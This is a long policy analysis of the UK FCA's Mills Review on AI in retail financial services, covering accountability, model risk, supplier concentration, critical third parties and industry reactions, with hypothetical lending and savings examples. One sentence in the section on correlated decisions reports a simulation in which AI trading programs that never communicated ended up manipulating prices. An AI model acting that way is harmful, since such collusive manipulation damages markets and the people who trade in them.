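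If the system had been set to pause whenever weekly approvals for any large group fell by more than a fifth, it would have stopped after about a week in May, with roughly 70 people wrongly refused instead of 900. That would be a stronger defence than having underwriters click "agree". The bank would still have to deal with the 70 wrongful refusals, and data protection law gives people a right to contest significant decisions made solely by a computer and have a human reconsider them.

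### Where Mills expects strain

Mills expects both regimes to run into difficulties only at the approver and observer levels. One difficulty is consent. Mills thinks one-off consent may not be enough when an agent acts continuously, and that customers may suffer harm before they know about it. For example, a customer might agree in January to let her bank's agent move spare cash into savings. By December the agent could have made thousands of small decisions, including one that left her short just before her rent was due. Her agreement in January is poor evidence that she accepted that risk.

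AI also makes it harder for a firm to show that customers understand what they are doing. A bank can test a leaflet by giving it to 100 people and asking them questions. If an AI system explains a loan differently to every customer, the bank has no single text to test and has to sample conversations instead.

Fair value is harder still under personalised pricing. Charging a borrower less because she is more likely to repay is usually fair. But suppose two borrowers carry the same risk, and the system offers one 9% and the other 11% because it predicts that the second won't shop around. On a £10,000 loan, the second pays roughly £200 more in the first year and gets nothing extra for it. Mills calls this "extraction". The bank's average margin could still look reasonable, so the bank would have to compare prices among similar customers to find the problem.

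Mills's fourth concern is whether humans keep meaningful control. Tamara Raoufi, a director at the law firm TLT, says in its *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* that the question "who is responsible?" gets harder to answer as AI acts for people. In a bank, the formal answer is usually easy, because somebody's name is on the Statement of Responsibilities. It is harder to say whether that person could have changed the result. One executive may answer for lending while another manages the supplier and a third sets the risk limits. Mills says the FCA may struggle to identify who was responsible in practice, or the responsible person may be unable to exercise real control.

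He mentions two developments that could ease the strain. Future models may be less opaque, and better assurance tools, which check models before and during use, could help managers take reasonable steps. The second seems safer to rely on, since Claire could have used such checks in May without understanding the model any better.

### How model risk management would have to change

Banks already use model risk management to catch faults like the one in Claire's system. They keep a list of the models they use, have people who did not build the models check that they work, and monitor them afterwards. The main UK document is the PRA's SS1/23, which Addleshaw Goddard lists among the regulators' AI publications. Its five principles for banks cover identifying and classifying models, governing them, developing and using them, validating them independently, and limiting the damage when they fail.

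Mills expects firms to extend this discipline to more complex systems and to greater reliance on outside suppliers. He gives less detail on how they should do this, but Claire's case suggests several changes.

A bank that validates its models once a year relies on them staying much the same in between. If a supplier updates its model every six weeks, an annual check would miss most of the updates. The bank would need to test each update before it went live, or get a contractual right to stay on the old version until it had tested the new one. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) includes contractual controls among the things firms should work on now. A small lender may find these controls hard to get from a large AI company.

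Firms would also have to list each use of a model rather than just each model. One general-purpose model might summarise complaints, draft letters and assess loans, and a fault that hardly matters when summarising complaints could be serious when assessing loans. Because such models can give different answers to the same question, validators would have to repeat each test and measure how much the results vary. For an agent, they would need to test whole sequences of actions, including what it does when another system sends it bad data.

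SS1/23 is for firms that the PRA supervises. A lender that only the FCA supervises could buy the same AI system as Claire's bank but would have no equivalent document to follow. The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime would still apply, but the lender would have to work out for itself how much validation they imply.

### The case for principles

Geale had told MPs that prescriptive rules would miss things in a fast-moving field. A rulebook written for the chatbots of 2023, for instance, would barely have covered agents that open accounts. In *AI and the FCA: our approach*, the FCA adds that principles are the best way to support UK growth and competitiveness. It claims only that existing frameworks mitigate "many" of the risks from AI.

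Firms mostly agree with this approach. *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, which the law firm Simmons & Simmons prepared for the industry body TheCityUK, drew on interviews and submissions from banks, investment platforms, insurers and wealth managers. TheCityUK's members wanted "targeted clarity" on how existing frameworks apply. This support has some practical value, because a bank that accepts the purpose of a rule is more likely to follow it when no supervisor is looking.

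One would also expect firms to want no new rules. In November 2025 the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), argued against introducing even additional guidance prematurely, and wanted supervisors to concentrate on "specific points of genuine uncertainty". It is right that regulators need to understand the technology first. But banks benefit from light rules whether or not their customers do, so their approval does not show that the rules protect customers well enough.

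### The case against relying on principles alone

The growth argument assumes that firms understand their obligations well enough to adopt AI. A cautious bank that cannot tell what the FCA would accept may decide not to deploy a useful system, while a less cautious competitor launches a worse one. Mills partly agrees, writing that clearer guidance on reasonable steps could give managers more confidence to adopt autonomous AI, and that wide adoption could help growth.

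Managers also carry a risk they can't easily measure. Claire can estimate how many borrowers will default from the bank's years of loan data, but she has few precedents for how the FCA judges managers whose AI systems drift. As a result, she may take too little care, or demand so many approvals that the system saves the bank nothing.

Neither objection requires an AI rulebook, and rules aimed at one technology would probably become outdated as quickly as the FCA fears. But a rule can be specific without mentioning technology. Since January 2022, the FCA has banned home and motor insurers from quoting renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. The ban applies whether an actuary or an AI model sets the price. A requirement that firms test suppliers' updates before using them on customers could last just as long. Mills was probably right to reject an AI rulebook, but his evidence does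 not rule out a few narrow requirements like this.

### Recommendations 3 and 4

Mills responds to the uncertainty by proposing to clarify the existing rules as AI systems become more autonomous. He links his third recommendation to the Senior Managers Regime, which he says still applies but which firms and regulators "will need to work through" as that happens. The FCA would monitor how much firms and consumers delegate to AI, and explain what the existing duties mean at each stage. Firms can do some of this themselves. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, by Skadden lawyers Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), suggests that firms map their "autonomy footprint", meaning where they let AI act and how freely.

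If the FCA waits until many lenders have removed their underwriters before explaining what Claire should monitor, thousands of customers may already have received automatic refusals. But if it explains too early, it may describe systems that nobody ends up using.

Recommendation 4, on expanding the AI Lab, could supply some of the missing detail, mainly through AI Live Testing, in which firms try their systems in real market conditions. The FCA says live testing is partly meant to explore ways of checking AI that are based on how a particular market uses it. Claire's bank might use its new system on a small share of real applications while underwriters separately assessed the same applicants. The FCA would then see which checks caught the fault and could describe them to other lenders.

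Live testing still involves few firms. In its September 2025 feedback statement, the FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. It began work with the first in October 2025 and promised an evaluation report after about 12 months. Testing for the second was due to start in April 2026, according to the FCA's page on the Lab. The FCA can learn a good deal about particular systems from ten to twenty firms, but most lenders will benefit only if it publishes what it learned in enough detail for them to copy.

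Charltons Quantum reports that the Lab now has an Agentic Academy. Mills was probably wise not to make the Lab a certifier as well. A certificate would give Claire something to show the FCA, but the supplier's next update could make it out of date, and she might stop doing her own checks.

### What the FCA has told firms since July

The FCA had started collecting material for its good and poor practice document before Mills reported. It invited firms to send it use cases, difficulties and requests for clarity through an online "AI Input Zone" by 19 June, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA outlines AI strategy shaped by industry engagement*. The planned topics were governance, model testing, fairness to customers and explainability.

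On 2 September, the FCA issued its first substantial publication for firms after the Review, on the narrower subject of how firms were using and preparing for advanced models with cyber capabilities. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) notes that the findings introduced no new rules, guidance or expectations, so a bank could learn what other firms were doing but not what the FCA would consider adequate.

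The FCA published the main document, *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, on 19 October. It drew its examples from talks with industry, its supervision of firms, and the AI Lab, including live testing and the sandbox. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Model testing and explainability are no longer headline topics, though governance could easily include both. The FCA also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers, as *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the next day.

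Latham & Watkins expect closer supervision, and advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. This suggests that the examples could work rather like rules in practice. If the FCA has publicly called a failure to test updates poor practice, a manager who later skips the test will struggle to argue that she acted reasonably. The examples give firms some clarity, but without the consultation that would come before a formal rule.

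Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA is ready to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 financial companies. Geale told MPs that he knew of no firm the FCA had warned about losing control of its AI. Both may be true, because a failing can be as minor as poor record-keeping. But the reported failings make it harder to treat the lack of earlier enforcement cases as proof that firms were managing AI well.

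On 19 November the FCA (2026) launched a platform of real examples of AI adoption to help firms spot trends and opportunities. It published its expectations for AI agents on 24 November and updated the October document on 1 December.

### How far this answers the MPs

Mills agreed that firms needed more clarity, but he did not provide the guidance that the Treasury Committee had demanded. The FCA published its examples, which cover consumer protection and accountability, ten weeks before the MPs' end-of-year deadline.

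Lawyers disagree about whether the findings give managers enough guidance. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks they do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). Latham & Watkins found enough in them to draw up action points for firms. Both can be right, since a bank may learn from examples what to improve without an executive learning when she has done enough to protect herself.

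The FCA could settle more of this by publishing a few borderline cases with its verdicts. Claire's case would be useful because the bank tested the update properly but left out the group that the update harmed. If the FCA said whether she had taken reasonable steps, and why, other managers would know much better how closely they need to examine their own systems.

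## Dependence on a few AI companies

A manager can test her bank's lending system, but she cannot see how many other lenders have bought the same one. Mills thinks the most significant change for the FCA to monitor is across the market as a whole, and he tends to discuss three different problems together. If a supplier fails, many firms could stop working at the same time. Firms that use similar models could make the same mistakes. A company that controls the app people consult could decide which financial products they see.

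These problems need different remedies. A bank with a backup supplier may keep operating through an outage, but if both suppliers trained their models on similar data, the bank may turn down the same borrowers whichever model it uses. Neither a backup supplier nor a model trained on different data helps a small insurer that a popular AI app leaves out.

### From chips to the customer

When someone asks an app about home insurance, the answer depends on several industries. Mills sets them out in a chart:

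| Layer | Examples he gives | How he describes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and energy | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google | High concentration |
| Data centres and cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Scale bottleneck |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral | Fast-moving competition |
| Phone operating systems | Android, iOS | Duopoly |
| Access to financial data | Open Banking, TrueLayer, Plaid | Intermediation risk |
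| Financial apps | Banks, insurers, lenders, fintech apps | High, evolving competition |

Google makes chips, runs data centres, develops models and owns Android. A bank that changes its model developer can therefore still depend on the same cloud company or make of chip. Mills accepts that concentration in chips would affect financial customers even if model developers competed fiercely.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, provides the best evidence on UK firms. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. In the 2024 edition, the top three suppliers' share was 73% for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. The evidence of concentration is therefore much stronger for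 cloud computing than for AI models.

Firms are also buying more of their AI systems from third parties, especially the most important ones. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The share for all AI systems rose more slowly, from 33% to 39%.

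About 100 firms completed the whole survey, and the ten that reported the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all systems reported. Those ten therefore heavily influence any figure given as a share of systems, and a typical firm may depend on outside suppliers more or less than such figures suggest.

### When one supplier fails

Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a major cloud outage affected numerous financial firms in October 2025. The outage is good evidence that a shared supplier can disrupt many firms at once, though the fault was in cloud infrastructure, not an AI model. Mills describes an outage or security breach at a model provider as a possibility.

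Suppose 100 insurers of equal size use AI to sort claims, 60 from supplier A and 40 from supplier B. Each of the 60 has a sensible backup plan, which is a contract to switch to B in an emergency. If A fails on the morning after a storm and all 60 switch, B's workload rises by 150% within an hour, and B may fail too. No insurer could have spotted this risk from its own records, because none knew how many others had chosen the same backup.

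Changing models is also harder than changing electricity suppliers. A new model may answer the same question differently, so a lender would want to test it before trusting its decisions. Mills adds that AI systems may store what they learn about users, which makes them more useful but harder to leave.

For now, many firms could probably fall back on their staff. The survey found that 80% of firms used AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, ifeng (凤凰网) reported. Falling back on staff becomes harder if firms stop employing people who know how to do the work.

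Firms don't know their suppliers' systems well. Only 24% reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. According to Wraight, 40% rated critical dependencies as a high or severe concern, and firms expected that share to reach 63% within three years.

The trade body techUK, whose members include large cloud companies, argues that UK finance does not need to own its technology to be "sovereign", provided it has control and choice. That seems right, since a bank that can move its work within a day is safer than one that owns a data centre and has no backup. But choice is limited when three companies have 79% of the market.

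### When many firms make the same decision

Someone refused a loan by one lender can usually try another, but this helps less if the lenders make the same mistakes. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy self-employed applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, one of these applicants who tries all five lenders has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being refused by all of them. If all five use the same model in the same way, the chance is 1 in 5.

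Real lenders would fall in between. They can give the same model different data, instructions and limits, and two different models can behave alike if they learned from similar material. Lenders also relied on the same few credit reference agencies long before they used general-purpose models, so some of this correlation is old, and the important question is how much AI adds to it.

In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In markets, the worry is that trading programs will buy or sell together. 凤凰网 describes a simulation from the Wharton business school in which AI trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by reacting to one another.

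A simulation shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show that it is happening in London. Fewer than a tenth of firms in the Bank's survey expected AI agents to execute trades within a year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Lending may deserve more attention at first, because people can be refused credit without a market crash that would alert the authorities. The FCA could get direct evidence by running the same 1,000 anonymised applications through several lenders' systems and counting how often the systems refuse the same people.

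### Who controls what customers see

Mills expects control of the interface, meaning whatever a customer talks to, to become a major source of market power. He describes five models:

| Interface | Its advantage | Mills's main competition concern |
|---|---|---|
| Phone system, such as an assistant built into iOS or Android | People already carry it | The phone company controls access |
| AI app, such as ChatGPT | Many people already ask it about money | The AI company controls access |
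| Bank app | The bank has the customer's trust and data | The bank favours its own products |
| Aggregator, such as a comparison site | It covers many providers | It may lack data or links to some providers |
| Customer's own agent | It can search widely on the customer's behalf | It may lack data or links to some providers |

The AI app model already exists in a simple form. Aviva launched an insurance app in ChatGPT in March 2026, and the comparison site MoneySuperMarket has one too. Mills also cites home-buying advice that NatWest launched in April. These are direct deals, in which a financial firm builds a link to one AI company's product. They are quick to set up but give incomplete coverage. Aviva's app shows Aviva's policies, and MoneySuperMarket's shows more of the market but not all of it.

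Suppose a small insurer offers the cheapest cover for thatched cottages but cannot afford to build an app for every AI platform. A cottage owner who shops only through ChatGPT may never hear of it. The policy is still on sale, but in practice she has less choice. Mills contrasts direct deals with private gateways and open standards. Private gateways connect many firms through one intermediary, which sets the fees and ranking. Open standards, such as those planned for Open Finance, would let any qualifying firm connect on similar terms, but they take longer to develop.

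AI companies would often replace existing gatekeepers. Insurers sell only about 30% of home policies and 20% of motor policies directly, and about 90% of first-time buyers get their mortgage through a broker. An AI app that competes with comparison sites might reduce their power and lower prices. It would be more worrying if one assistant became the default on most phones. Mills points to Apple Pay and Google Pay as evidence that a service built into a phone can spread quickly.

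There is little evidence so far that AI companies have this power over financial products, and few people yet use AI to choose home or vehicle insurance. AI companies are also not subject to some of the duties that apply to regulated firms, which could help them win customers.

Large financial firms may gain as well. Mills says only the very largest could both get access to Anthropic's Mythos model and afford to test their systems against it. In an FCA survey of financial advice firms, 95% of large firms were using or considering AI in the advice process, compared with 48% of small ones. However, some small firms told Mills that they benefit from waiting while bigger rivals make the early mistakes.

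### If agents move savings quickly

Some of the people Mills consulted feared that AI agents could make banks more fragile by moving savings as soon as a better rate appeared. He calls the general effect "hyper-switching".

A hypothetical building society has £1 billion of savings. It has lent £850 million as mortgages and keeps £150 million in cash and assets it can sell quickly. Savers with £200 million use AI agents to find better rates. When a rival raises its rate by 0.3 percentage points, the agents move all £200 million within a day. The society is £50 million short, and it cannot ask its borrowers to repay their mortgages early. If the same savers had taken ten months to leave, it would have lost £20 million a month and had time to attract new money.

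The society could match the rival's rate, but paying savers an extra 0.3 points on £1 billion would cost £3 million a year. To recover that from borrowers, it would have to charge them about 0.35 points more, or roughly £700 a year on a £200,000 mortgage.

Building societies are more exposed than large banks because the law requires them to raise at least half their funding from members. Mills wants regulators to give particular attention to mutuals and credit unions, though he did not assess how many might have to merge.

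The example leaves out several protections. Savers cannot normally empty a fixed-term account early, and a sound lender can borrow from the Bank of England against its mortgages. The danger would be greatest if many agents followed the same rule, so the problem is partly one of correlated behaviour. Fast withdrawals can also happen without AI. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. Those customers were frightened, whereas the agents would only be looking for a better rate, so they could withdraw money even from a healthy lender.

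None of this is likely soon, because few people would give AI real-time access to their banking data and agents still lack much of what they need to act. But supervisors could now ask small lenders how they would cope if a fifth of their easy-access savings left in a day.

### What the resilience rules cover

Operational resilience rules apply to the financial firm. It has to identify its important business services, meaning those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten market integrity. For each one it sets an impact tolerance, the longest disruption it can allow before that harm occurs. An insurer might decide that urgent claims can wait no more than 48 hours. The insurer then has to work out which suppliers its claims service depends on and test whether it could stay within the 48 hours if, for example, its AI model was unavailable for a week.

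The critical third party regime applies to the supplier. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury can designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it (HM Treasury, 2024). It must consider how much essential services depend on the supplier, and how many and what kinds of firms use it. The process usually starts with a regulator's recommendation and takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

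The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee the supplier, which must follow six fundamental rules (Pinsent Masons, *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*). It must also test how it would cope with failures, assess itself and report incidents in stages (Thomas, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). Regulators can also call for a review by an independent expert. Designation is not authorisation, and financial firms remain responsible for choosing and checking their suppliers (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026).

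By early December 2026 the Treasury had designated nine suppliers as critical third parties. It started in July with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

The Treasury has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop AI models, but the Treasury designated them as providers of cloud services and other technology. Oversight covers only systemic services, meaning those that matter to the whole financial system, so Google's designation does not put the Gemini app under the FCA's supervision. It is less clear whether oversight covers an AI model that a bank rents through a designated company's cloud, because that depends on whether the service counts as systemic.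 The MPs had wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI providers too, but so far it has mainly designated cloud companies.

Leaving out the specialist AI developers is defensible because, in 2024, model supply was much less concentrated than cloud supply and few firms yet let AI act without close supervision. The regime applies to any technology, so the Treasury could add OpenAI or Anthropic later. But if banks came to depend on one model within a few months, as they might after a big improvement, the model could fail before the six-month process of adding its developer was complete.

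### Widening the regime

The regime covers only systemic risk because Parliament created it to protect the financial system. A supplier can do a lot of harm without threatening that system. Suppose 30 small lenders use a model that starts rejecting self-employed applicants after an update. The service never goes down and no lender fails, but thousands of people lose access to fair credit. The lenders would have to answer to the FCA, but the supplier would probably fall outside the regime.

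Mills notes that the FCA's powers under the regime are "currently restricted to systemic issues" and recommends that it consider asking the government to strengthen them. He does not say what the new powers should be. The government could let the authorities designate suppliers that could harm many consumers, even if they could not destabilise the financial system. It could also let the authorities oversee how well a service works, as well as whether it keeps running. In the lending example, the FCA might then require the supplier to warn lenders about updates and help them investigate faults.

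The first change would bring in more companies, and the second would give regulators more to check. Together they would come close to direct regulation of AI models used in finance, even though Mills does not propose licensing developers. Lenders might also check their suppliers less carefully if they thought the FCA was doing it for them. A narrow duty to give notice of important changes would address much of the problem, with less risk that lenders would relax their own checks.

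In October the government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). This power might help with security, but it would not by itself show the FCA which lenders use the same model.

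### Recommendation 2: a joint plan for AI incidents

Mills's second recommendation is that the FCA consider working more closely with other authorities. He divides the domestic work into three areas: risks centred on financial services; fraud, financial crime and cyber risks; and consumer, data and competition issues that span several sectors. He wants the FCA to have a suitable relationship with the AI Security Institute so that the FCA learns early about model advances that could affect finance.

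Firms seem to want stronger coordination at home and abroad and closer scrutiny of third-party models. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that industry responses called for both. The Bank and the FCA set up an AI Consortium with industry in May 2025. Its members are looking at concentration among model providers and at AI in credit and trading, according to an April 2026 letter from the Bank and PRA that RegAlert reproduced.

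The most practical part of the recommendation is a joint plan for AI incidents. If attackers broke into a model provider, 200 UK firms might have to decide whether to disconnect it. The PRA would focus on banks' ability to keep operating, the FCA on customers, and the Information Commissioner on stolen data. If each body gave different instructions, some firms might disconnect while others waited. A plan could settle in advance what counts as a serious incident, who leads, and who speaks to the public and the supplier.

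The authorities already have a technology-neutral framework for responding to major disruptions, but Mills thinks an AI incident might involve more countries and a wider set of partners. The obvious objection to his recommendation is that it adds to the work of too many existing groups. It lists more than a dozen forums, networks and official bodies, and Mills himself suggests looking for ways to rationalise their work. Adding an AI section to the existing framework and rehearsing it would probably achieve more than setting up another committee.

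Foreign cooperation is harder to replace, because most of the main AI companies are American. In January 2026 UK regulators signed an agreement with their EU counterparts on overseeing critical suppliers, two months after the EU designated 19 of its own (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). A month later he called on governments to test frontier models more before companies release them (Lyon, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*, 2026). Such tests could find a dangerous cyber capability, but they would not show how 30 lenders will later use the model.

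### Recommendation 6: supervising with AI

The sixth recommendation is for the FCA to consider building what Mills calls an agentic supervisory model, in which AI tools would help the regulator process applications, check firms' reports and watch for patterns across the market.

An example of faulty lending shows what such tools could add. Suppose 40 lenders each receive 400 applications a month from self-employed people and normally approve 60% of them, or 240. A shared model then changes slightly, and approvals fall to 57%, or 228. Each lender sees 12 fewer approvals, which could easily be chance, since its monthly total typically varies by about ten. Across all 40 lenders, however, approvals fall by 480, while chance typically changes the total by only about 60. The FCA could therefore detect a problem that no lender would have noticed.

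It would still have to find the cause. Approvals might have fallen because the economy had worsened and more applicants were likely to default. A supervisor can use a tool to work out where to look, but someone then has to ask the lenders what changed.

The comparison also works only if all 40 lenders send the FCA recent figures and define "self-employed" in the same way. Mills wants to move from periodic reports towards more continuous data, which he says could reduce one-off requests. A large bank might be able to automate this, while a lender with 20 employees might have to rebuild its records. He suggests phasing the change in and giving small firms simpler systems or more time. He does not estimate the cost to small firms or the FCA, so it is hard to say whether the benefits would justify it. Starting with a few important figures, such as approval rates and complaints, would be cheaper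 than collecting everything in case AI can use it.

More monitoring would also produce more false alarms. If the FCA checked each of its roughly 50,000 firms once a week and wrongly flagged 1% of them, supervisors would get 500 false alerts a week. They might start dismissing alerts without reading them properly, or bother firms that had done nothing wrong. Mills recognises that the FCA would have to set its thresholds carefully so that closer monitoring does not discourage reasonable risk-taking.

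He would limit the FCA's own AI to the approver level, where it might draft a request for information and a supervisor would sign it off. He also says the FCA should meet the standards of explainability, auditability and human oversight that it expects of firms. Supervisors, like customers, can approve things too readily, so the FCA would need to check how often its staff reject the AI's proposals.

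The FCA might also come to depend on the companies whose influence it is trying to track. If it rented its monitoring tools from the same supplier as the lenders, an outage could leave it unable to monitor the market just when many firms were in trouble. If they shared a model, the FCA's checks might miss the same faults as the lenders' checks. The FCA could reduce this risk by using a different supplier for its most important tools, keeping simple statistical checks that need no AI model, and regularly practising monitoring without AI.

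## How industry, advisers and consumer groups responded

The first public comments on the Mills Review came mostly from businesses that it could help or harm. Four trade-press round-ups, IFA Magazine's *Industry reacts as FCA publishes Mills Review into impact of AI*, International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Actuarial Post's *Comments on FCAs landmark review of AI in financial services* and one in Retail Banker International, quote 16 organisations besides the FCA. All 16 are companies or trade bodies, and hardly any of them criticised Mills. They disagreed about what should follow from his findings, usually in ways that suited their own business. These nine took the clearest positions:

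| Who | What they do | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Moneybox | Savings and investment app | The same standards for AI as for regulated firms |
| PIMFA | Trade body for wealth managers and advisers | Oversight of AI services, whoever provides them |
| Fidelity International | Investment company | More freedom for financial firms to help customers |
| Quilter | Wealth manager with its own advisers | A leading role for financial firms in AI services |
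| Investment Association | Trade body for investment managers | Practical expectations and tools from the FCA |
| Broadstone | Pensions consultancy | People to treat AI as a starting point only |
| Capco | Consultancy to financial firms | No new AI rulebook |
| ArvatoConnect | Runs customer service for other companies | Clearer guidance on proving good outcomes |
| TrendAI | Cyber security company | Firms to test their AI and share signs of fraud |

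### Will AI close the advice gap?

Wealth and advice firms particularly liked the parts of the Review about making advice cheaper or offering other kinds of guidance, according to Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026). Brian Byrnes of Moneybox thought AI could help millions of people make better decisions. Marianna Hunt of Fidelity agreed that too few people get advice, but wanted to address this through targeted support from authorised firms. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which sells software for assessing investors, said that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" would not close the gap, because AI has to understand the client.

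They disagree more about whose AI people should use than about what AI can do. Fidelity could offer targeted support, and Oxford Risk's software is meant to supply the understanding that Greg Davies finds missing. His criticism still has some merit, since GPT-5.2 gave better financial advice in some respects when requests were more detailed. But a general-purpose chatbot can also ask its user for details, so AI companies could reduce this weakness.

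Quilter surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults with the research firm Boring Money. The survey found that 42% of savers and investors would be comfortable with AI explaining financial concepts, and 24% with AI recommending investments. Sam Christopher, a director at Quilter, concluded that people see AI mainly as a way to understand their finances, not as a replacement for professional advice. That may understate the threat to advisers, because only about 9% of adults use traditional advice in a year. AI could therefore become a serious competitor even if three-quarters of savers never took its recommendations.

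Nearly half of the consumers in Quilter's survey said they would trust AI more if a regulated provider guaranteed that its information was accurate. This result favours Quilter, which is itself a regulated provider. Such a guarantee would be of little value unless it obliged the provider to pay when the AI was wrong, and Christopher did not discuss that.

None of the 16 organisations said that AI would take its own customers. Whether advisers lose business depends on who switches to AI. An adviser who charges 1% a year would earn £150 from someone with £15,000 and £3,000 from someone with £300,000. The adviser would probably turn the first person away, so would lose nothing if that person asked ChatGPT. If the second person left, the adviser would lose £3,000 a year, but the advice gap would not shrink, because that person already had advice.

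Brokers may be more exposed because they are paid to help people choose products, which an AI agent could do. The round-ups quote no mortgage or insurance brokers. San Nakra-Shah, co-founder of ChilliMint Europe, came closest to describing their problem by predicting that banks, insurers and lenders will compete to be the option an AI recommends. Nakra-Shah worked on contactless cards at Barclays and expects caution about AI to fade as it did with those cards. But people can tell immediately whether a card payment has worked, while they might not discover for 20 years that a chatbot gave them bad pension advice.

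The pensions firms were more cautious for that reason. David Brooks of Broadstone worried that people would make bad decisions based on "good-looking AI answers", and wanted them to check with their pension scheme or a professional. Sami Saadaoui of Lumera, which sells pensions technology, was more optimistic about AI but wanted it to add to human expertise rather than replace it.

### Should AI platforms have the same duties as regulated firms?

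Byrnes made the strongest demand, saying that AI that influences financial decisions or provides guidance should meet the same standards as any provider of regulated financial services and give customers the same protections. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA wanted "a level playing field for regulated firms". Financial Planning Today's *FCA urged to protect consumers from ‘bad AI pension decisions’* reports that she wanted appropriate oversight of AI-driven decisions whether a traditional firm, a technology company or an AI agent provides the service. Moneybox and PIMFA's members pay to comply with rules that chatbot companies mostly avoid, so both would gain from equal treatment.

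Taken literally, Byrnes's proposal would treat chatbots more strictly than the law treats people. A newspaper can publish a guide to pensions without FCA authorisation, but a chatbot that gave the same explanation would have to meet the standards of a regulated firm. He may have meant to cover only help that resembles regulated advice.

Hunt would narrow the difference by having financial institutions "empowered to do more", which means letting Fidelity and its competitors say more to their customers. She asked for no new duties on AI companies. Her approach would give people a better alternative to ChatGPT, but no new protection if they kept using it.

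Some commentators thought the matter was further along than it was. International Adviser's headline referred to "proposed changes" to the perimeter, but Mills had proposed a study. John Allan of the Investment Association praised the FCA's "commitment to secure the perimeter", though its Board had made no such commitment. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright read the Review more accurately, saying that Mills was asking whether the rules needed to evolve, not proposing an immediate crackdown on Big Tech.

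Byrnes and Fritzsche assumed the rules needed updating for AI platforms. If Fatchett is right to dispute the FCA's view of the regulatory perimeter, PIMFA could ask the FCA to enforce existing law.

### Is clearer guidance enough?

Charlotte Byrne, who leads on AI at Capco, was pleased that the FCA had not proposed a separate AI rulebook, which she thought might soon be out of date. She said firms' priority was to put the existing principles into practice, which consultancies like Capco are paid to help with.

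James Towner of ArvatoConnect also accepted the Consumer Duty as the right standard, but he thought that the more decisions AI takes, the harder it gets for a firm to prove that customers had good outcomes. He said that telling firms to follow the Duty could become "a way to pass responsibility to firms" if the FCA did not explain what evidence it wanted.

Towner cited research by his company, ArvatoConnect, in which more than three-quarters of finance leaders believed their AI strategy could exclude vulnerable customers. Only a quarter were testing their systems on realistic cases of vulnerability and building clear routes to human support. ArvatoConnect has a commercial reason to publicise such findings, and to be counted in the first figure, respondents only had to think exclusion was possible. The second figure also weakens his case against the FCA, because a bank does not need new guidance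 to test its chatbot on the case of a customer who has lost her job and cannot pay her mortgage.

Guidance would do less to settle who pays when an AI agent makes a mistake. Emma Banymandhub, who runs The Payments Association, cited its research on UK online merchants, in which 58% believed that AI agents had already made purchases on their sites but only 41% were confident in the liability rules for those purchases. The first figure measures only belief, and merchants may not be able to tell an agent from a person. If an agent orders two sofas instead of one, it would take a contract, a rule or a court, rather than an example of good practice, to determine whether the customer, the shop or the agent's supplier bears the cost.

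OpenPayd, which provides payment infrastructure, said that much of the responsibility for getting agentic payments right would fall on companies like itself, because they build the controls on identity, authorisation and fraud. It wanted the Review to recognise this role, but it did not offer to refund customers when those controls fail.

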